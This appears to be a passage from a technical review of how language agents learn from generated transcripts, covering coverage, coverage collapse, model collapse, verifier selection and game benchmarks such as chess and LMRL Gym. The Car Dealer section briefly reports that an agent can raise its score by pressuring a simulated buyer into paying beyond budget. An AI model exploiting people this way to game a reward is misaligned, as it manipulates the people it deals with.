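A small $C$ means good coverage. If a generator solves three equally common tasks with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/100, then $C=(2+10+100)/3\approx 37$. The hardest task accounts for most of $C$ but barely affects the average success rate, which is about 20%.

Coverage limits how often best-of-$N$ sampling fails. This method draws $N$ responses from the generator and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it misses the optimum only if all $N$ responses do. For one prompt, the probability of that is

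$$(1-p_x)^N\le e^{-p_xN}\le\frac{1}{p_xN}.$$

Averaging over prompts gives a failure rate of at most $C/N$. In the example, 373 attempts per task are enough to keep failures below 10%. The bound is loose, since the true failure rate at 373 attempts is below 1%. It also assumes that the scorer identifies the best response.

Coverage falls quickly as conversations get longer. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, the agent picks the right reply at each turn half the time, and one wrong reply spoils the result. The agent gets all ten replies right with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or once in 1,024 attempts. Over twenty turns, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Small improvements at each turn compound in the same way. An agent that is right 60% of the time succeeds over ten turns once in 165 attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time succeeds about once in three.

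Real conversations are usually more forgiving, because an agent can recover from a poor question. Scoring each turn would also help. If a developer could check every reply immediately, reset the simulated partner to the same point and try again, the ten turns would take only about twenty replies in total.

Online reinforcement learning needs some successes before it can start. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TailSFT* that a prompt gives no learning signal if every attempt scores zero, and that a group of $K$ attempts, each succeeding with probability $p$, contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A group of sixteen attempts at the ten-turn conversation contains a success only 1.6% of the time.

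Cloning before reinforcement learning can reduce that chance further. Ordinary cloning keeps raising the probability of demonstrations that the model already fits well, which lowers the probability of other responses that might also earn a reward. Malladi and colleagues therefore skip the examples on which the model has already improved most. With OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the share of coding tasks solved at least once in sixteen attempts was up to 17 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the single-attempt success rate was up to 4 percentage points higher.

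### When training makes the best reply rarer

Best-of-$N$ always samples from the original generator, so coverage stays the same. In online reinforcement learning, every update changes the policy that supplies the next samples, so coverage can change too. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the average reward can rise steadily while the best response becomes exponentially rare. They call this coverage collapse.

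They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. Each of its steps follows the direction in which the average reward $J$ rises fastest. If every reply has its own softmax score, a step of size $\alpha$ changes the score of reply $a$ by

$$\alpha\,\pi(a)\,\bigl(\mu(a)-J\bigr).$$

The change is proportional to how often the policy already gives the reply. A common good reply can therefore grow at the expense of a rare better one, as in this small example with $\alpha=1$:

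| Reply | Mean reward | Starting probability | After one REINFORCE step | After one exact round of reward-weighted cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.137 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.741 | 0.863 |
| Bad | 0.0 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.000 |
| Average reward | | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The REINFORCE step raises the average reward but makes the best reply slightly rarer. Once the bad reply has almost vanished, the best one becomes more likely again, though very slowly if it has become rare. If its probability is one in a thousand, doubling it takes about 2,500 steps of this size.

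The theorem describes a task in which the decline is far steeper. The generator starts with a coverage of at most 6, so it gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, training must first pass through a policy whose coverage is on the order of $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $c$, and the number of steps grows at least in proportion to that coverage. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by four doubles the exponent. Best-of-$N$ would find the best response in the same task with a handful of samples.

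A KL penalty for moving away from the generator does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak, or the policy cannot get close to the highest reward. Dropping a good reply also adds little to the divergence. If a policy drops a reply that the generator gives 10% of the time and otherwise keeps the generator's proportions, the KL divergence is only $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105.

Resetting the reference policy solves the problem. The developer uses a strong penalty, trains until the policy is close to the best one under that penalty, and then measures the next penalty from the new policy instead of the original generator. Let $\eta$ be the inverse of the penalty's strength. Each exact round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

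$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta r(x,y)}.$$

The best response always has the largest factor, so its probability never falls. After $t$ rounds, the average reward is below the highest reward by at most $\log C/(\eta t)$. With $\eta=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a generator with a coverage of 6 comes within 0.1 of the highest reward in 18 rounds, and one with a coverage of 1,024 does so in 70.

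The rounds can be approximate. If each ends close enough to its target, then for most prompts the policy gives an optimal response at least half as often as the original generator throughout training. However, the number of samples in the guarantee still grows in proportion to $C$, so resets keep a rare success within reach, but finding it can still take many samples.

Both results use simplified settings. The collapse theorem concerns one constructed task with a single prompt, a separate score for every response and exact gradients, and it does not establish how often collapse occurs in practice. The full guarantees for resets treat a whole response as one action and assume that rewards and policy scores are linear in the same fixed features. Neither setting includes a partner who replies. Resets have some practical support. Huang, Jiang and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 training recipe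 whose developers reset the reference because the penalty had begun to dominate training and slow it down.

### How often to refresh the transcripts

Developers also have to decide how long to train on one set of transcripts before generating another. Wang and colleagues show that when the starting policy rarely makes the best choice, generating new transcripts infrequently can work much better than generating them after every step, even though older transcripts reflect the current policy less closely.

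If the set is refreshed at every step, their procedure is the same as REINFORCE and can drift towards a common second-best action. Taking many steps on one set lets the policy approach the reward-weighted target, in which the best action has a larger share than before. Suppose there are $K$ actions and the policy initially chooses the best one with a small probability $x$. If the set is refreshed at every step, the number of training steps grows at least as fast as $x^{-(K-1)}$. With a suitable refresh interval, proportional to $1/x$, it grows no faster than $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For four actions and $x=0.01$, these expressions equal 1,000,000 and about 460, though each bound also has an unknown constant factor.

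In a simulation, the best action earned a reward of 1, the second-best 0.7 and the others 0.3. Training with constant refreshes stalled for a long time at 0.3 below the best reward, which means the policy had settled on the second-best action. Refreshing every 512 steps brought the shortfall close to zero. When the policy started out choosing the best action 90% of the time, the refresh interval made almost no difference. In another test, where the policy started at 70% and the learning rate was higher, training with long intervals was slower at first.

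These results assume a single decision and unlimited samples in each set, so even a one-in-a-million action appears in the data. A real set may not contain that action, and training longer on the same set can't add it.

Infrequent refreshes and reference resets both let the policy approach a target that favours the best reply before the target moves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues' guarantee also holds for a version that draws new samples at every step but keeps the reference fixed for a while. This suggests that a stable target matters more than the age of the samples.

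### Improving without an outside score

The methods described so far need a score from outside the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study how a model could improve without one. Training a model on its own outputs cannot add information it lacks, but the model may have knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. In what they call sharpening, the model scores its own responses, and training shifts probability towards the highest-scoring ones.

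The simplest such score is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole response. It is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest score can be very hard. Choosing the most likely token at each step may miss it. Suppose 60% of responses start with "yes" and 40% with "no", and "yes" has two equally likely continuations but "no" has only one. Choosing step by step then produces a "yes" response, which has probability 0.3, even though the single "no" response has probability 0.4. This method is certain to find the most likely response only if that response has a probability above one half.

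One way to sharpen a model is to sample several responses to each prompt, keep the most likely one and fine-tune on it. Coverage again determines how many samples are needed, but the "optimal" response is now the most likely one. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can need fewer if the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

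In tests with seven models and six tasks, keeping the most likely of 50 responses often gave more accurate answers than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on responses selected by likelihood also improved accuracy in the subset of cases where it was tested.

Like a majority vote among generators, sharpening helps only if the most likely response is a good one. Otherwise, it makes the model more consistently wrong. This is a particular concern for conversational agents, because a model's most likely question may simply be the most conventional one.

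### Whether a model can judge its own answers

A model can also judge whether its own answers are correct. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the generation-verification gap to measure how much this could help. The gap is the average score of the answers after the model's judgements have filtered or reweighted them, minus the average score of all its answers.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers among those it accepts is

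$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.3}=64\%,$$

so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, however strict the judge.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all judging methods, even though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pre-training compute, at least when the judge reasoned before giving a score. The researchers also had models judge each other's answers. The gap was wider with stronger judges and narrower with stronger generators, because the stronger generators' remaining errors were harder to spot.

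The results also depended on the task. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered correctly 41.5% of the time, and filtering by its own judgement added only 0.3 points. Sudoku should suit self-judgement better, since checking a solution is much easier than finding one. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7B model gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for some models to check.

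When Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on their own accepted answers to mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. A quicker method of judging, which used the probability the model gave to the label "Correct", gave no further improvement after one round. The models became more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but less likely to solve it within many attempts, possibly because they rejected rare correct answers that they failed to recognise. Some of the first-round improvement also came from learning the required answer format.

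In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recognition less than recall. The gap between recognition and recall usually closed with enough exposure to a fact. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The trivia questions may therefore have shown no gap because the models had learned the answers either well or not at all, though neither study tested this explanation.

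After Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. Similarly, a customer-service agent that judges its own transcripts could approve replies based on an old refund policy.

### What happens without selection

A model that retrains on all its own outputs, without scoring them, can deteriorate over successive rounds. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this problem, known as model collapse. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear from the model's outputs and its behaviour narrows.

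Sampling alone can cause such a loss. If an agent uses an opening once in 1,000 games on average, a set of 1,000 new games has a 37% chance of not containing it. A clone that exactly copies the proportions in a set without the opening will never use it.

If the agent with three replies retrains in this way on finite sets of its own replies, ignoring their rewards, the proportions drift by chance until only one reply remains. Each reply's chance of being the one left equals its starting probability, so reply A takes over in 70% of runs, B in 20% and C in 10%. The average reward across all runs stays at 0.33, but in the runs where A takes over, the agent ends up earning 0.2. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore recommends looking at single runs, since a developer of a large model can usually afford only one. In its experiment, the final model's diversity vanishes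 with probability one.

Neural networks show a similar loss, although they do not copy proportions exactly. *SIGMA* (2026) describes how a language model that repeatedly imitates its own samples gradually loses low-probability text. A larger set of samples doesn't necessarily help. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unselected outputs performed worse than the generator, which had learned from only a fiftieth as many examples.

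### What selection and fresh data change

Selecting among generated outputs can reverse the decline. *Beyond Model Collapse* rates the verifier, which scores or checks the outputs, on a scale from 0.5 (random selection) to 1 (perfect selection). With 10 million examples, the trained model began to outperform its generator at a rating of about 0.6.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of retraining over five rounds. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 7,000 grade-school mathematics problems and 374 programming problems. The table gives the model's accuracy on new problems.

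| Training data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All its own answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Its own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its own correct answers, plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Training the model on all its own answers made it worse, but training it on only the correct ones made it better than it was at the start. Outside answers clearly improved it further in mathematics but hardly at all in programming, perhaps because there were so few training problems.

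The "outside" answers came from the original Gemma 2 2B. In mathematics, Amin and colleagues gave it a budget of 56,000 attempts per round, divided among the problems that the current model had failed to solve. More attempts at the hard problems were therefore enough to produce the extra gain, without a better generator. Even when half of the outside answers in the training data were wrong, accuracy in mathematics still reached 43.8%.

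Their theorem gives conditions under which outside answers suffice even if most of them are wrong. It assumes that at least a fraction $\beta$ of them is correct in every round, that the verifier never misjudges the model's own answers, and that the learner reproduces its training data perfectly. Once a correct outside answer enters the data, the model sometimes repeats it, the verifier accepts it, and correct copies accumulate until they outweigh the earlier mistakes. If the outside answers have a suitably small weight, the number of rounds needed to reduce the error rate to $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\beta$. With 7,000 prompts, $\beta=0.1$ and a target error of 5%, 58 rounds with 170 attempts per prompt are enough.

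The most demanding assumption is that $\beta$ stays above a fixed level even when only the hardest prompts remain. A generator whose chance of success on those prompts is close to zero would need a rapidly growing number of attempts to meet it. The theorem also covers only the training prompts.

If the verifier makes systematic errors, repeated selection teaches them to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, where the model estimates an unknown vector $\theta^*$. The verifier accepts examples that fit its own estimate, $\theta_c$, closely enough. Let $d_k$ be the expected squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the model's own estimate after $k$ rounds. Ignoring sampling noise, this distance satisfies

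$$d_k\le\rho^{2k}d_0,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

At first, selection removes noise, so the model can improve even if the verifier is somewhat wrong. Over many rounds the model converges to $\theta_c$, and its progress stalls or reverses unless $\theta_c$ equals $\theta^*$.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the outputs that a verifier judged most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so it supplied knowledge that the generator lacked. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. In a test on news summaries, a small language model retrained with selection improved and then levelled off. Without selection, it stayed near its starting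 score for 15 rounds, so unselected retraining does not always cause a visible decline.

Selection can also reduce diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a verifier with only narrow local data can itself cause collapse by removing variety that later rounds need. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on reward-selected outputs improved at first, then deteriorated if the number of samples stayed the same in every round. Increasing the number each round gave steadier gains, although some models still declined after very long fine-tuning.

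Developers can also keep the original human data in the training set or add new human data in each round. Yi and colleagues note that letting the data accumulate can keep errors within bounds, but that without a verifier nothing moves the model towards a better answer. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that even a 0.1% share of generated data can stop a model from improving further. Not everyone would call that collapse, since the model has not necessarily become worse. *Position* (2025), a paper about the competing definitions, warns that researchers can disagree about whether the same results show collapse.

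For a conversational agent, fresh human data would mean records of conversations with people. These records could also correct errors in how the simulated partner behaves. Selecting transcripts by the agent's score may leave those errors in place or even reinforce them.

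## Experiments with fixed transcripts of games

Games are convenient for testing these predictions because the rules usually determine the winner, so no model has to judge the outcome. Human chess games provide the clearest test of whether a clone can beat the players it learned from.

### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested their majority-vote theory on games from Lichess, a free chess server. They made three training sets from about a billion games played between January and October 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each set to predict the game record one character at a time. The training data included the moves and the result of each game, but no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules.

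Lichess rates its players with Glicko-2, a system that gives each player a number and a margin of uncertainty. To place the models on the same scale, the researchers had three weakened versions of Stockfish, a chess engine, play several hundred games against bots that imitate people of known strength. The three versions received ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each model then played 100 games against each version, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

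At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always picks its most likely continuation, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. At ordinary temperature, neither exceeded the rating cap of its training data, as the theory predicts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap even at low temperature.

The first model's gain is too large to be a measurement artifact. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 4% against the weakest Stockfish, and a player rated 1450 would score about 36%. But ratings describe typical play. The model typically plays better than any player in its data, though some of those players' best games may be better than its typical game.

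### Where the extra strength comes from

A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then lose the queen. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them should help most in the few positions where blunders are likely. Zhang and colleagues checked this with the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000. At every move of 100 games played at low temperature, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model at ordinary temperature and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

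Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to 39.95%, which is a large gain given that a game has 38 such moves. The gain varied by position and exceeded 5 points in some. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at ordinary temperature.

Most middle-game positions occur only once in the data, so there can be no vote among moves recorded for the same position. The network has to treat similar positions alike instead. In a map of its internal representations, games with similar winning chances tend to lie close together, which gives some support for this.

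Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of temperature outside chess. Several language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately at low temperature. In an artificial classification task with five noisy experts, the trained model beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

### Why the third model stopped at its cap

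The researchers' explanation is a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. To check, they measured how much players disagree in a given position. If $p(a)$ is the share of players who choose move $a$ among $m$ legal moves, the measure is

$$\frac{-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)}{\log_2 m}.$$

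The measure of disagreement is 0 if all players choose the same move in a position and 1 if they choose every legal move equally often. With 20 legal moves and players split evenly between two of them, it is about 0.23. Averaged over about 3,000 common positions per training set, disagreement was highest in the set with players rated up to 1000 and lowest in the set with players rated up to 1500.

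This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle game. It also counts every disagreement, even between two equally sound openings, where voting cannot improve play. The three sets differ in skill as well as diversity, so a direct test would compare sets with equal skill but different diversity.

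Size alone doesn't explain why all three models, playing without a board, ended up near 1500. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, reports matches played by a 210-million-parameter model, also called CHSM8, that learned from players rated 1800 and above. It beat the published version of the third model by 363 rating points, with 163 wins, 30 draws and 7 losses, but beat Chess-GPT by only 166 points. Chess-GPT is also a character-by-character model and is the same size as the third model, but its training data had no cap on player ratings. The two smaller models may also have differed in more than their data.

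Badanin's results do not show whether CHSM8 outplays its own sources, because they use an engine's rating scale instead of Lichess's. However, one experiment shows that a model trained to imitate a strong player does not necessarily become as strong. Badanin trained a version of CHSM8 further on games by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. It then predicted his moves better, but its rating fell from 1890 to 1850. One plausible reason, which Badanin did not test, is that many of a grandmaster's moves work only if the player has calculated what follows, and the model plays without search.

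### From human players to model-written transcripts

The chess study shows that imitation without any scores can beat every source if the sources make different mistakes. It can't show that transcripts from language models meet that condition, because its games came from thousands of people, each with their own weaknesses. Even a thousand games from one language model come from a single source, so a policy trained to imitate them will copy any mistake the model makes consistently.

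In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, members of the same group (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the condition explicit. They invented a world of fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew part of it and held false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the experts' writings. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1.

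The result is less surprising given that, on an average question, 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter their votes over many wrong ones. The researchers drew each expert's errors independently, which is the assumption most in doubt for language models. If 30 experts had shared one misconception, their wrong answer would have received more votes than the right one.

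Abreu and colleagues also studied the case the original theory left open, in which experts write mostly about what they know. Here the model can do well even if experts share misconceptions, because correct statements outnumber false ones on each subject. Experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could train an accurate model if there were many of them and they kept closely to their subjects. A developer could imitate this by assigning each generating model the tasks it does best.

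### Eight tasks on one scale

The chess models learned only by imitation. In *LMRL Gym* (2023, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025), Abdulhai and colleagues trained agents by several methods on the same transcripts to compare imitation with methods that use scores. The trained agents are all versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so their absolute scores are of historical interest, but the differences between methods are still informative.

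| Task | Source of the transcripts | Number | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 85% random moves, 15% from an imperfect maze solver | 1,240 | 11% |
| House navigation | Two programs, each perfect in half of the house and random in the other | 2,500 | 26% |
| Wordle | A program that guesses at random two thirds of the time | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| Chess | Stockfish at varying strengths | 625,000 | 60% |
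| Chess endgames | Stockfish mixed with random moves | 97,756 | 59% |
| Twenty questions | GPT-3.5, then smaller models trained on its games | 100,000 | 31% |
| Guess My City | As for twenty questions | 100,000 | 53% |
| Car Dealer | Language models as seller and buyer | 19,000 | 53% |

Besides ordinary and filtered cloning, the researchers tested two offline methods that estimate action values. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) works backwards from the end of a game and assumes the best known continuation at every step. The simpler method, Monte Carlo returns, predicts the reward that followed in the transcripts, so it judges each action by how the generator went on to play. Both methods use their estimates to adjust a clone's word probabilities. The main online method was PPO, which was limited to fewer than 100,000 new samples.

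The scores run from 0 for the lowest possible return to 100 for the highest, with the dataset average fixed at 50. If $R$ is an agent's mean return, then

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}50\,\dfrac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\text{avg}}-R_{\min}} & \text{if } R\le R_{\text{avg}},\\[2ex] 50+50\,\dfrac{R-R_{\text{avg}}}{R_{\max}-R_{\text{avg}}} & \text{if } R>R_{\text{avg}}.\end{cases}$$

Both reference points have limitations. In the maze, the researchers estimated the average by simulating a player who chooses each move as often as it occurs in the data. A score of 100 means perfect play in the maze, but in twenty questions it means a return of only −12.6, while a guesser who halves the list every time never gets a return below −8.

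The published scores for the two guessing games contain an error. In Guess My City, cloning has a published score of 30, which would put it below the dataset average, but its mean return of −17.0 is above the average of −18.8. The published scores for the trained agents roughly fit a straight line from 0 at a return of −20 to 100 at −10, which ignores the dataset average. The formula above gives cloning a score of 59, and the table gives recalculated scores for Guess My City.

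| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | Best offline method | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 99.9 (ILQL) | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 76.3 (ILQL) | 42.4 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 47.3 (ILQL) | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 (Monte Carlo) | 77.5 |
| Guess My City | 59 | 68 | 87 (Monte Carlo) | 68 |

### A maze that no transcript crosses

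The maze offers the best evidence of stitching. Abdulhai and colleagues divided it into three parts and confined each transcript to one of them, so only games that began in the same part as the goal could reach it. An agent that starts elsewhere has no complete route to copy, but ILQL still learned nearly perfect routes from all 25 starting positions, with a mean return of −6.97 compared with a best possible return of −6.84. From starts outside the goal's part, it beat every transcript in the data.

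Filtered cloning kept only the successful games, which succeeded largely because of lucky starting positions, so it learned little about the rest of the maze. Monte Carlo returns scored 75.0. This method identifies which moves led to the goal more often, but it estimates each move's value as if the moves after it would be as aimless as those in the recorded games.

The second version of the maze tests how much stitching depends on recognising shared states. The agent sees only the nearby walls and its own past moves, not its coordinates. ILQL's score fell to 76.3, and Monte Carlo returns dropped almost to the dataset average. A conversational agent is closer to this situation, since transcripts don't label the point a conversation has reached.

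PPO could explore the maze freely but still did worse than ILQL. In some runs its performance rose and then collapsed, for reasons the researchers could not identify. In their test on a plain grid without text, Q-learning played perfectly both online and offline, so the maze itself was not too hard for online learning.

The house task tests whether an agent can combine two generators with different strengths. The agent has to pick up stale food in the living room and put it in the kitchen fridge, but each of the two programs that produced the transcripts can navigate only half of the rooms. The programs succeed in 26% of the transcripts. Trained agents succeeded 39% of the time with cloning, 54% with filtered cloning and 88% with ILQL. PPO reached 81%.

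The majority vote may also explain the result of cloning in Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word and learns after each attempt which letters are right. The program that wrote the transcripts picked a random word from a list of 400 in 66% of its turns and a word that fitted all the clues in the rest. A perfect clone of this program would score 50, but cloning scored 79.9. If ten words still fit the clues, the program is about 22 times as likely to guess any one of them as any one word that doesn't fit, so a clone that always makes the most likely guess would always choose a word that fits. Sampling at low temperature would therefore explain the high score, but no experiment checked this. ILQL scored 97.7, close to the score of a strong scripted player.

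### Chess with too little data

In full games of chess, no method reached the dataset average, and the scores overstate how well the agents played. Each illegal move subtracts one point and the lowest possible return is −401, so an agent with a mean return of −16 still scores 48. Between 22% and 35% of the agents' moves were illegal. The agents won no games, while the engines in the transcripts had won 60% of theirs.

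The agents used the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' models had only 50 million and reached 1500. Those models trained on 12.5 billion characters of game records, or about 25 million games at 500 characters each, while Abdulhai and colleagues' agents had 625,000 games. The amount of data is a likely cause, but this is untested, and the two studies also differed in how they represented the board and treated illegal moves.

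Another explanation, from Abdulhai and colleagues, is that after a few poor moves an agent reaches positions that are rare in its transcripts, where it plays even worse. This would explain why filtered cloning made the most illegal moves of all, since it had trained only on won games and then had to play from losing positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same problem in a much stronger chess network, which imitates games played with search but has to play without it and so reaches different positions.

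GPT-4, prompted with a few example games, scored 0 in both chess tasks, although its mean return in full chess corresponds to about 40 on the stated scale. Language models have improved a great deal since. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), the general-purpose models Gemini and Sol reached about 2200 and 2070 on the Lichess scale over 32 games each, and a model built for chess reached 2697.

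### Endgames and the value of new games

The endgame task starts with only the two kings and one or two strong pieces on the board. The agents rarely made illegal moves, and PPO did far better than any offline method. To test whether PPO did better only because it had collected better games, Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a clone on those games. Together with a version of PPO that learned offline, this gives four combinations of method and data. The table shows how often each won from 645 test positions.

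| Training data | Cloning | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 26.2% | 28.4% |
| Games PPO played during training | 38.6% | 88.4% |

Neither the new games nor the learning method helped much alone. A clone trained only on games from the last ten rounds, when PPO played best, still won only 41.3%. A perfect clone of those games should win nearly as often as PPO, so this one must have copied them poorly. It had only about 5,000 games to learn from, at 512 per round. The comparison leaves out an offline value method trained on PPO's games, so it doesn't show how much of PPO's advantage came from exploration and how much from judging individual moves better.

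The best offline score of 50.2 also understates how well offline learning worked. A score of 50 represents the average return on the original mix of positions, but the researchers removed the easiest positions from the test. Even so, the agent trained with Monte Carlo returns won 69.3% of its games, compared with 59% in the transcripts.

ILQL won only 56.7% of games. About 93% of the positions in the data are unique, so a method that combines parts of different games has to rely on the network to identify similar positions, and errors in doing so can build up as the method works backwards. This is a plausible explanation for ILQL's weaker result, but the researchers did not test it.

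### Guessing games and a car sale

Language models wrote the transcripts for the other three tasks, so these tasks bear most directly on how far the generating model limits the learned policy. In Guess My City, the agent has to find out which of 100 large cities its partner comes from, and it may ask open questions, such as ones about local food. The transcripts have an average return of −18.8. An agent trained on Monte Carlo returns reached −11.2, which means it needed seven or eight fewer questions per game. Filtered cloning on the best tenth of the games reached −15.2.

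The methods rank in the same order on twenty questions. The dataset average was −17.3, which cloning improved to −16.0, filtered cloning to −14.6, ILQL to −14.2 and Monte Carlo returns to −13.9. In both games the offline agents clearly beat the generator's average, but the published averages do not show whether they also beat its best games.

Monte Carlo returns beat ILQL in all three conversational tasks, whereas ILQL did better in the maze. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that working backwards is harder to do well with complex language. Free conversation also has fewer recognisable shared states where ILQL can stitch transcripts together, but no experiment distinguished between the two explanations. PPO did worse than both offline methods in the guessing games, perhaps because its samples were limited or its training was unstable.

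Without any training on these games, GPT-4 outscored every trained agent in Guess My City (92.3) and twenty questions (95.7). Abdulhai and colleagues point out that a closely related model, GPT-3.5, wrote the conversations from which the simulated partners learned. GPT-4 also has far more knowledge of cities than a small GPT-2. Neither explanation has been tested, but the maze results suggest that knowledge matters, because world knowledge doesn't help in an unfamiliar maze and GPT-4 scored 78.2 there, well below ILQL.

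In Car Dealer, the agent sells cars to three types of buyer: one wants discounts, one wants features and one is impatient. The improvements were small. Monte Carlo returns scored 57.2, filtered cloning 54.8 and prompted GPT-4 53.5, while ILQL and cloning stayed below 50. Some simulated buyers also yield easily to pressure. In one sample conversation, a buyer with a $10,000 budget gave in after the seller repeated a price of $15,000 several times. An agent can raise its score by exploiting such a buyer.

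Learning from rewards did not make the conversations noticeably less natural. Sixteen people rated examples from the three tasks and found 59% of the Monte Carlo agent's examples at least acceptably natural, compared with 56% of GPT's. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Newer tests with model-written games

*GEM*, which presents a set of simulated environments for language agents, observes that the training of these agents has been moving away from fixed datasets and towards learning by interaction. A newer experiment with recorded games, by Tajwar and colleagues, uses the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, as both the generator and the trained agent. This removes a difficulty with the *LMRL Gym* results, where the two could differ in prior knowledge.

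Tajwar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the successful games. For each secret, they then paired the game won in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen worse one, and trained the model to make the agent's words in the better game more likely relative to those in the worse game. Unlike filtered cloning, this method also learns from failed games. But it compares whole games, so it does not stitch together good parts of different games.

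On new secrets, the average success rate over ten kinds of game rose by a relative 47%, which would take a model from 40% to about 59%. The trained model also needed fewer turns. The trained and original models both played at a temperature of 0.7, so a temperature difference can't explain the gain.

Some of what the model learned carried over to games it had not trained on. In one test, it had 20 tries to find out which of several buttons gave a reward most often. After training only on the other nine kinds of game, it chose correctly 62% of the time, up from 42%. In Mastermind, training on the other games barely helped.

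The trained model improves on the generator's average performance. In 20 attempts at each training secret, the original model won at least once for 96% of the cities but only 45% of the Wordle words and 40% of the Battleship boards. Tajwar and colleagues therefore say that the starting model must already show good behaviour within a reasonable number of attempts. They expect online learning to do better but lacked the computing resources to try it.

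Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) combined the two approaches in simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. A language model supplied the first set of transcripts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then explored on its own and improved on the language model's policy. The transcripts were meant to cover both the situations an optimal policy would meet and the actions it would take in them.

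## Experiments with self-play

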